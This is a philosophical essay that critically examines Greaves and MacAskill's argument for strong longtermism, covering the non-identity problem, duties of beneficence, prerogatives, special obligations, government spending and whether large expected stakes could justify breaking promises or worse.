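Mogensen puts more weight on the non-identity problem, which arises because what we do now changes who will be born. If we make life in the year 3000 much happier, the world may be better, but it isn't better for any of the people alive then, because without our efforts they wouldn't have existed.

Southan's *Summary*, a short account of Mogensen's paper, describes a woman who can have a mildly happy child, a different and gloriously happy child, or no child, and who would be equally content with each. It seems permissible for her to have the mildly happy child rather than none, and to have no child rather than the gloriously happy one. So why would it be wrong for her to have the mildly happy child rather than the gloriously happy one, even though that makes the world less good?

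Mogensen doesn't offer this kind of reasoning as a proof, since permissions don't always carry over from one comparison to the next. You may break a lunch date to save a stranger at great risk to your own life. You may also spend the afternoon playing video games rather than take that risk. But you may not break the lunch date to play video games. He explains this with Joshua Gert's distinction between a reason's *justifying* strength and its *requiring* strength. The chance to save the stranger has great justifying strength, because it can make breaking a promise permissible, but little requiring strength, because it can't oblige you to give up even a trivial pleasure.

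Mogensen suggests that the value of happy future lives may justify an act without requiring it. A donor could then be fully justified in putting the far future first, and perhaps even in breaking some of her other duties to do so, but she would do nothing wrong if she declined. The same view explains why a couple needn't have a child just because the child would be happy. It therefore applies to preventing extinction as well as to improving the future, at least with respect to the happy people who would live later.

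He argues that higher stakes make no difference. If the woman may choose the less happy child once, she may do so every time she faces the same choice, and the total loss of well-being can grow without limit. The step from once to every time is questionable. You may turn down any one appeal from a charity, but it doesn't follow that you may turn down every appeal you receive.

Mogensen also considers a version of the view in which we have a duty to prevent lives that aren't worth living. If a permanent AI dictatorship would make billions of people wish they had never been born, we could have a duty to prevent it, even though those people would not otherwise exist. His objection is therefore strongest against projects that aim to make a good future better.

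Greaves and MacAskill reply that governments clearly ought to fight climate change. Most of the expected damage will fall on people who aren't yet born, and any serious climate policy will change which people are born. If future well-being created no duties when a policy had this effect, governments would have hardly any duty to prevent most of that damage. This is a good reply to the claim that happy future lives have *no* requiring strength. But their requiring strength could be greater than zero without growing in proportion to the number of lives. Governments might then have a duty to cut emissions without having a duty to put the far future first in everything.

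### Is there a general duty to do good?

In *Against a Moral Duty to Make the Future Go Best*, her chapter in the 2025 Oxford volume, Charlotte Unruh objects to the way premise 1 treats beneficence, the duty to help others. Greaves and MacAskill seem to assume that we have a general duty to do as much good as possible, which prerogatives then limit. Unruh thinks the duty itself requires only that we help others often enough, and leaves us a lot of freedom to choose whom we help and how. She draws on David Wiggins, who thought that a beneficent person sets out to rescue a particular person or support a particular cause, not to increase the total amount of good in the world. On this view, we don't need a prerogative to excuse us from doing what is best, because we never had a duty to do it, and helping future generations is one of many ways to fulfil the duty we do have.

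Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to utilitarianism, replies that this gives us too much freedom. Suppose someone is drowning and your finger is resting on a button that would send a robot lifeguard. Refusing to press it because you are committed to promoting music instead would be indecent. If there is also a button that supports the arts, and only the first one you press will work, some people may think you can let the stranger drown and support the arts. But if the lifesaving button would prevent a genocide, you clearly have to press it. Chappell also denies that doing the most good means caring about an abstract total. We can care about each person separately and still help more people rather than fewer when we have to choose.

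His button cases are a serious problem for Unruh if she thinks we may ignore chances to do far more good even when they require no sacrifice. But they don't settle the dispute about the far future, because the victims of a genocide are existing people who each stand to lose their lives. Heikkinen similarly notes that in the cases that make the stakes principle plausible, such as lying to a murderer to save ten people, the individual claims on the high-stakes side are at least as strong as those on the other side. In the choice between bednets and AI safety, the strongest individual claims may well be on the bednet side, where less is at stake overall.

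Chappell also replies that we shouldn't care so much about the word "duty". Good people want to act well, not just to avoid doing wrong, so they will choose the far better option whether or not they have to. Greaves and MacAskill state DSL in terms of what one "ought" to do, and Chappell thinks this can mean what we have most reason to do. DSL is easier to defend on that reading, and it could still change how a conscientious donor spends her money. But it would no longer imply that a donor who buys bednets instead has done anything wrong.

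## Prerogatives, special obligations and the limits of sacrifice

Premise 2 is the claim that today's most important decisions are of the kind premise 1 describes, where a great deal is at stake, no serious side-constraint stands in the way, and personal prerogatives are comparatively minor. Greaves and MacAskill defend this claim for most people in rich countries. They say the stakes are high enough on at least their main and low population estimates. They think the claim is clearest for someone dividing a fixed charitable budget or choosing a career. They are less sure about how large the budget should be, and about how much a society should spend on the far future.

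### Dividing a fixed budget

Suppose a woman has decided to give away $10,000 this year and is choosing between bednets and AI safety. She gives away the same amount either way, so the choice doesn't affect her standard of living. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley (2021) state a principle that fits her case. We must choose the option with the best effects when those effects are much better and any difference in personal sacrifice is comparatively small. You may refuse to wade into a pond to fetch a child's football, even if her joy would outweigh the damage to your clothes, but you must wade in if she is drowning. They think the choice between long-term and short-term projects is more like the second case.

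The donor may still have a prerogative. If her brother died of malaria, bednets may matter to her in a way that AI safety does not. In the 2019 version, Greaves and MacAskill argue that this kind of attachment is too weak to outweigh the stakes, since a middle-class person in a rich country could do as much good as saving millions of lives by giving away half her income.

But for a single donor, the stakes are high only in expectation. On the 2021 figures, $10,000 spent on AI safety lowers the risk of catastrophe by one in ten billion. On the low estimate of the number of future lives, this saves 100 million lives in expectation, while the same money spent on bednets saves 2.5. The gift to AI safety will almost certainly make no difference to whether a catastrophe happens, though.

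Greaves and MacAskill respond to this worry by pointing out that it isn't fanatical to wear a helmet because of a one-in-a-million risk of dying, which is roughly the risk of cycling 35 miles. A society that spends $1 billion on AI safety has about a one-in-100,000 chance of averting a catastrophe, which is higher. For a $10,000 gift, the closest everyday comparison they find is wearing a seat belt for a one-mile drive, which lowers the risk of death by about one in a billion, and they doubt that people wear seat belts for that reason. They are inclined to think that our intuitions about tiny probabilities are unreliable, but they count the reliance on such probabilities among the weakest points in the case for ASL.

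It is a bigger problem for DSL. The donor could agree that AI safety is the better option in expectation but still think a prerogative gives way only when she has a realistic chance of making a difference. If so, she may buy bednets in memory of her brother.

### Choosing a career

Greaves and MacAskill illustrate career choice with Adam, a young graduate who can train as a development economist or as an AI safety researcher. They think AI safety research is better in expectation, for the same reasons they think AI safety is the better use of money. They concede that choosing a career for the sake of the far future may involve some sacrifice, but they don't think it comes close to a sacrifice too great for morality to require.

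This is plausible if Adam would enjoy either job. But suppose he grew up among poor farmers and has wanted to work on rural poverty since he was twelve. He would lose much more by giving that up than a donor loses by switching charities.

Bernard Williams described a chemist, George, who objects to chemical and biological weapons but could slow their development by taking a job that would otherwise go to someone more zealous. Williams thought it absurd to require George to set aside his commitments whenever that would do more good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives* explains that the case involves more than sacrifice, because George thinks taking the job would be wrong. Adam has no such objection to AI safety research, but his prerogative covers most of his working life, which makes it harder to call minor.

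### Two ways to limit sacrifice

When a donor also chooses how much to give, giving more leaves her with less. Samuel Scheffler proposed that an agent may give her own interests *M* times as much weight as other people's. She may then decline to make a gift if *M* times her loss is at least as great as the good the gift would do.

Suppose *M*, the weight a donor may give her own interests relative to other people's, is 1,000. A $4,000 gift to a bednet charity saves about one life, so she may refuse to give if she would lose the equivalent of at least a thousandth of a life. If she has fifty years left to live, that is about 18 days. The same multiplier gives very different results for AI safety.

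| Use of $4,000 | Expected lives saved | Cost to the giver that would justify refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Bednets | 1 | 0.001 lives |
| AI safety, restricted estimate | 4,000 | 4 lives |
| AI safety, low estimate | 40 million | 40,000 lives |
| AI safety, main estimate | 40 trillion | 40 billion lives |

The most she can lose is her own life, so she is never permitted to refuse to fund AI safety on any of the three estimates. The same is true of her next $4,000 and the $4,000 after that. She would need an *M* of 4 million on the restricted estimate, and 40 billion on the low one, to be as free to refuse as she is with bednets.

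In *Moral demands and the far future* (2021), Mogensen argues that philosophers have overlooked this problem because they usually discuss what the rich owe to poor people alive today. In a talk, *What does the future ask of us?* (2019), he supposes that there could be 10¹⁶ future people. Lowering the risk of extinction by a millionth of a percentage point is then worth 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 100 million lives. Scheffler's prerogative would excuse you from dying to achieve this only if it allowed you to value your own life at more than 100 million times a stranger's. Mogensen calls such weights "beyond obscene".

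A multiplier of any ordinary size makes premise 2 easy to defend, because every prerogative is then minor compared with the stakes. But those prerogatives include saving your own child, which Greaves and MacAskill concede may be absolute, so they need to allow for some limit that doesn't depend on the stakes.

The obvious candidate is a cap on the total sacrifice that morality can require. McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, describe this as a hard-to-locate point at which people have done all that duty demands and may decline to do more. Greaves and MacAskill reply that even if there is a cap, rich societies and nearly all individuals in rich countries are far from reaching it. They say they have nothing to add to the literature on demandingness.

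Greaves and MacAskill are probably right that most people are far below any plausible cap, but this isn't enough to establish DSL. Suppose a lawyer could give away $50,000 a year and still live decently, and morality can require her to give at most $10,000. One person's giving hardly affects how much good the next dollar does, so $10,000 does about a fifth as much good as $50,000. If a near-best option has to achieve 90 percent of the greatest benefit available, she would have to give $45,000. She ought to give more than she does now, but she may stop far short of what DSL requires. A cap is therefore compatible with Greaves and MacAskill's closing claim that we ought to do a lot more for the far future than we currently do, but not with DSL as a claim about how much to give.

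They could instead apply DSL only to the $10,000 and say that she must spend whatever she does give on a near-best project. Her case would then again be about a fixed budget.

### Fair shares and permanent emergencies

Liam Murphy proposed another limit, under which you need to do only what would be your share if everyone did their part. This makes duties to the global poor much lighter, because there are so many rich people to share the cost. But Mogensen argues that it can make duties to the future heavier. He uses a standard economic model in which each generation divides its output between consumption and investment. If investments earn 4 percent a year, the annual risk of extinction is 0.1 percent, and a 10 percent rise in consumption is equally valuable to rich and poor, each generation should consume only 0.1/4, or 2.5 percent, of its output and save the rest. Saving that much makes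 sense only if later generations will keep saving too. We have much less reason to save for a generation that is going to spend everything, so the demands on us are greatest when we can expect everyone else to comply.

Southan reports that models without pure time preference recommend saving between 50 and 97.5 percent of income. Caring more about inequality reduces the required saving, since later generations will probably be richer. But it also increases what rich people owe to poor people now, so it does not remove the burden.

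Mogensen's model also raises a difficulty for the comparison with wartime Britain. Elizabeth Ashford defended utilitarianism by arguing that it demands so much only because the world is in a constant state of emergency. The model includes no emergency and no poverty within a generation, yet every generation has to save the same enormous share. Britons in 1940 could hope that their sacrifices would end, which may be part of why morality could require them. The comparison works better if the risk of extinction is unusually high this century and will later fall, since our sacrifices would then be temporary too.

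David Sobel argued that the demandingness objection counts the burdens a moral theory places on people who must help, but ignores the burdens a more permissive theory places on people who go without help. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that a duty applies to the person who must act, so only the burdens on her make it demanding. But Mogensen points out that Sobel's argument is of little use to a longtermist anyway. If donors must put the far future first, today's poor go without help. And because of the non-identity problem, a future person with a mediocre but worthwhile life usually couldn't have had a better one.

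### Duties to particular people

Greaves and MacAskill mention only side-constraints and prerogatives in the stakes-sensitivity argument, so we have to infer from the wording of the premises where special obligations fit. A father's duty to look after his daughter isn't a prerogative, because he can't waive it. It isn't clearly a side-constraint either, since side-constraints forbid actions, and he could neglect her by doing nothing. If it is neither, premise 1 doesn't cover it.

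Suppose he has saved $4,000 for an operation that would let her walk without pain. He may give away the money for his own holiday, but surely not the money for her operation. Yet if only a comparatively minor prerogative limits what he must sacrifice, premise 1 implies that he ought to cancel the operation and fund AI safety.

The exception for saving your own child's life has a similar gap. Greaves and MacAskill say only that this may always be *permissible*. On this account, a father who let his daughter die in order to fund AI safety would have declined to use a permission, and she would have no complaint against him, though most people would think she had a very serious one. The simpler principle in *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking* is no better here, because it counts only the agent's own losses, and most of the loss would be the daughter's.

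Promises are easier to classify, since philosophers usually list promise-breaking with killing and lying among the things that side-constraints forbid. But premise 1 makes an exception only for *serious* constraints. Suppose a woman has promised her brother $4,000 for a deposit, and he has already given notice on his old flat. She may break her promise if she needs the money to save a stranger's life. On the low estimate, giving the $4,000 to AI safety would save 40 million lives in expectation, so it seems she ought to break her promise for that too. But then nobody could rely on a promise of money from a conscientious longtermist. Greaves and MacAskill could reply that people who break their word do less good in the long run. That is often true, but her brother would say she owes him the money whether or not it is.

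A cap on sacrifice limits only what a person must do for the general good, so it doesn't help a friend to whom she has special obligations. As McNaughton and Rawling note, we may have to make large sacrifices, even of our lives, rather than betray a friend.

The natural fix is to count weighty special obligations as serious side-constraints. This makes premise 1 more plausible, but it makes premise 2 false whenever such an obligation competes for the same money or time. A donor with a fixed charitable budget is mostly unaffected, since she has presumably already set aside what she owes her family. Adam is also unaffected, unless he has dependants whom only one of the two careers would support. But someone deciding how much to give would have to meet her obligations first, and DSL could apply only to what was left. DSL is hardest to apply to governments under this fix, because they owe something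 to every citizen.

### What a government may spend

Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, suggest that the case for longtermism may be stronger for institutions than for individuals. Governments have a better chance of making a difference. They also have no private projects to give up, and we expect legislators to set aside their friends and families when they make laws. But Schmidt and Barrett leave open whether a government may favour its own citizens, and whether longtermist institutions would demand more of individuals. Both questions matter a great deal for premise 2. If a government cuts flood defences to fund AI safety, the loss falls on the people whose homes flood, and the government has taxed those people partly to protect them.

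Schmidt and Barrett also observe that justice is owed to particular people, whereas a duty to do good need not be. Residents who lose their flood defences can say that the government has wronged them. If humanity dies out, the people who would have lived later will never exist, so nobody can have wronged them. A government may still have to spend money on the far future, depending on how much it owes its citizens. If it owes them only a decent level of security and public services, a rich country could provide that and have a lot left over. If it owes them as much protection as it can afford, there will be nothing left for DSL to apply to.

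How much this matters depends on how much spending longtermism supports. Greaves and Tarsney offer a rough model in which the world divides its income between consumption and reducing existential risk. Both have logarithmic returns, so doubling the spending on either halves the value of the next dollar. They assume the world now spends 0.001 percent of GDP on reducing the risk. If the next dollar spent on this does 10 times as much good as a dollar given to the world's poorest people, the best share is about 0.25 percent of GDP. If it does 10,000 times as much good, the best share is about 71 percent, which leaves about $3,571 per person a year for everything else.

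With the restricted estimate's factor of 4,000 for AI safety, the best share in this model is half of world GDP. Greaves and Tarsney say that the case for logarithmic returns is far from conclusive, and the assumption may fail at such high levels of spending. But the example shows how easily the paper's figures lead to demands that no government could make of its citizens.

The size of the sacrifice also depends on what the money is spent on. Greaves and Tarsney imagine a bleak society in which most people work on preventing catastrophes and live on rice and beans, with little healthcare and no arts. They contrast it with one where good education, a healthy economy and competent government are among the best ways to reduce risk, so people alive today benefit too. They find the bleak version somewhat less plausible, because real people would burn out or rebel. If it did turn out to be the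 best option, they would sooner deny that we must always do what is best than change their view of what is best. But they think we would probably still have a duty to move significantly towards it.

In their chapter of the 2025 Oxford volume, Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that strong longtermism is a poor guide for democratic governments because it would justify demanding extreme sacrifices from the present generation. As Schmidt and Barrett report, they also argue that most projects to reduce extinction risk are competitive by the cost-benefit standards of rich countries, even if we count only people alive now.

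The 2021 figures for AI safety support this. If $1 billion lowers the risk of a catastrophe that would kill everyone by one in 100,000, it saves about 3,400 American lives in expectation, at roughly $300,000 each. US agencies commonly value preventing a death at around $10 million. The pandemic figures are much less favourable. Spending $250 billion to reduce a 1 in 22,000 extinction risk by 1 percent saves only about 150 American lives in expectation, at well over $1 billion each, so the programme would have to be justified mainly by the ordinary outbreaks it prevented. If a project passes the test, a government can fund it as part of its duty to protect its citizens, without relying on premise 1 or premise 2. But a government following this test would stop funding projects once they no longer pass, which may be long before its options are near-best for the far future.

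### Whether the argument would justify atrocities

If the stakes can override promises, they might also override the prohibition on killing. In footnote 38, Greaves and MacAskill answer the worry about the guillotine partly by suggesting that such a constraint may be absolute or nearly absolute.

A "nearly absolute" prohibition on killing doesn't rule out much when the estimated benefits are so large. If the prohibition gives way once a million lives are at stake, then on the low estimate, giving $100 to AI safety is enough to override it. So Greaves and MacAskill need to say either that the prohibition is absolute or that a tiny chance of an enormous benefit can't justify killing anyone. The second option is attractive, but then they have to explain why the same tiny chance is enough to justify breaking a promise to a brother.

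Greaves and MacAskill also reply that some alternative will almost always do a similar amount of long-term good without an atrocity. This is convincing about the French Revolution but less so about money, because more money can nearly always do more good. A carer who could steal $4,000 from a rich employer might give away her own savings instead, but she could also do both. On the low estimate, the stolen money would add another 40 million expected lives. Greaves and MacAskill would therefore have to say that the constraint against theft is serious enough to hold even when the stakes are that high, and few people think it is close to absolute.
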